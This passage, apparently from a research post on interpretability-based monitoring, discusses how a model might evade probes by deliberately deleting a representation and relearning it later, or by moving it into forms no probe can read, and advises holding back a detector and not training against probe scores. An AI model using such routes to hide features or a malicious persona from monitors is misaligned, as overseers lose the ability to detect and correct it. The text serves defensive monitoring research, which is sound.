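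They don't claim to have found every route, and they mention that a model might deliberately delete a representation and relearn it later. Every known form of movement leaves a readable trace, but there is a selection effect here, because a form that no probe could read would be much harder to discover. In the toy network, the researchers could have noticed one anyway, because they knew the best possible accuracy with and without the unwanted feature. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for a malicious persona, and a CAFT model that behaves well produces very little misbehaviour to check against.

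This is a good reason to use refitted probes for monitoring but not to feed their scores back into training. A probe fitted after the last update doesn't affect the model's training unless developers respond to a bad reading by adjusting the run and trying again until the reading improves. Developers should hold back at least one detector, with its own labelled examples, until they have chosen the model to deploy.
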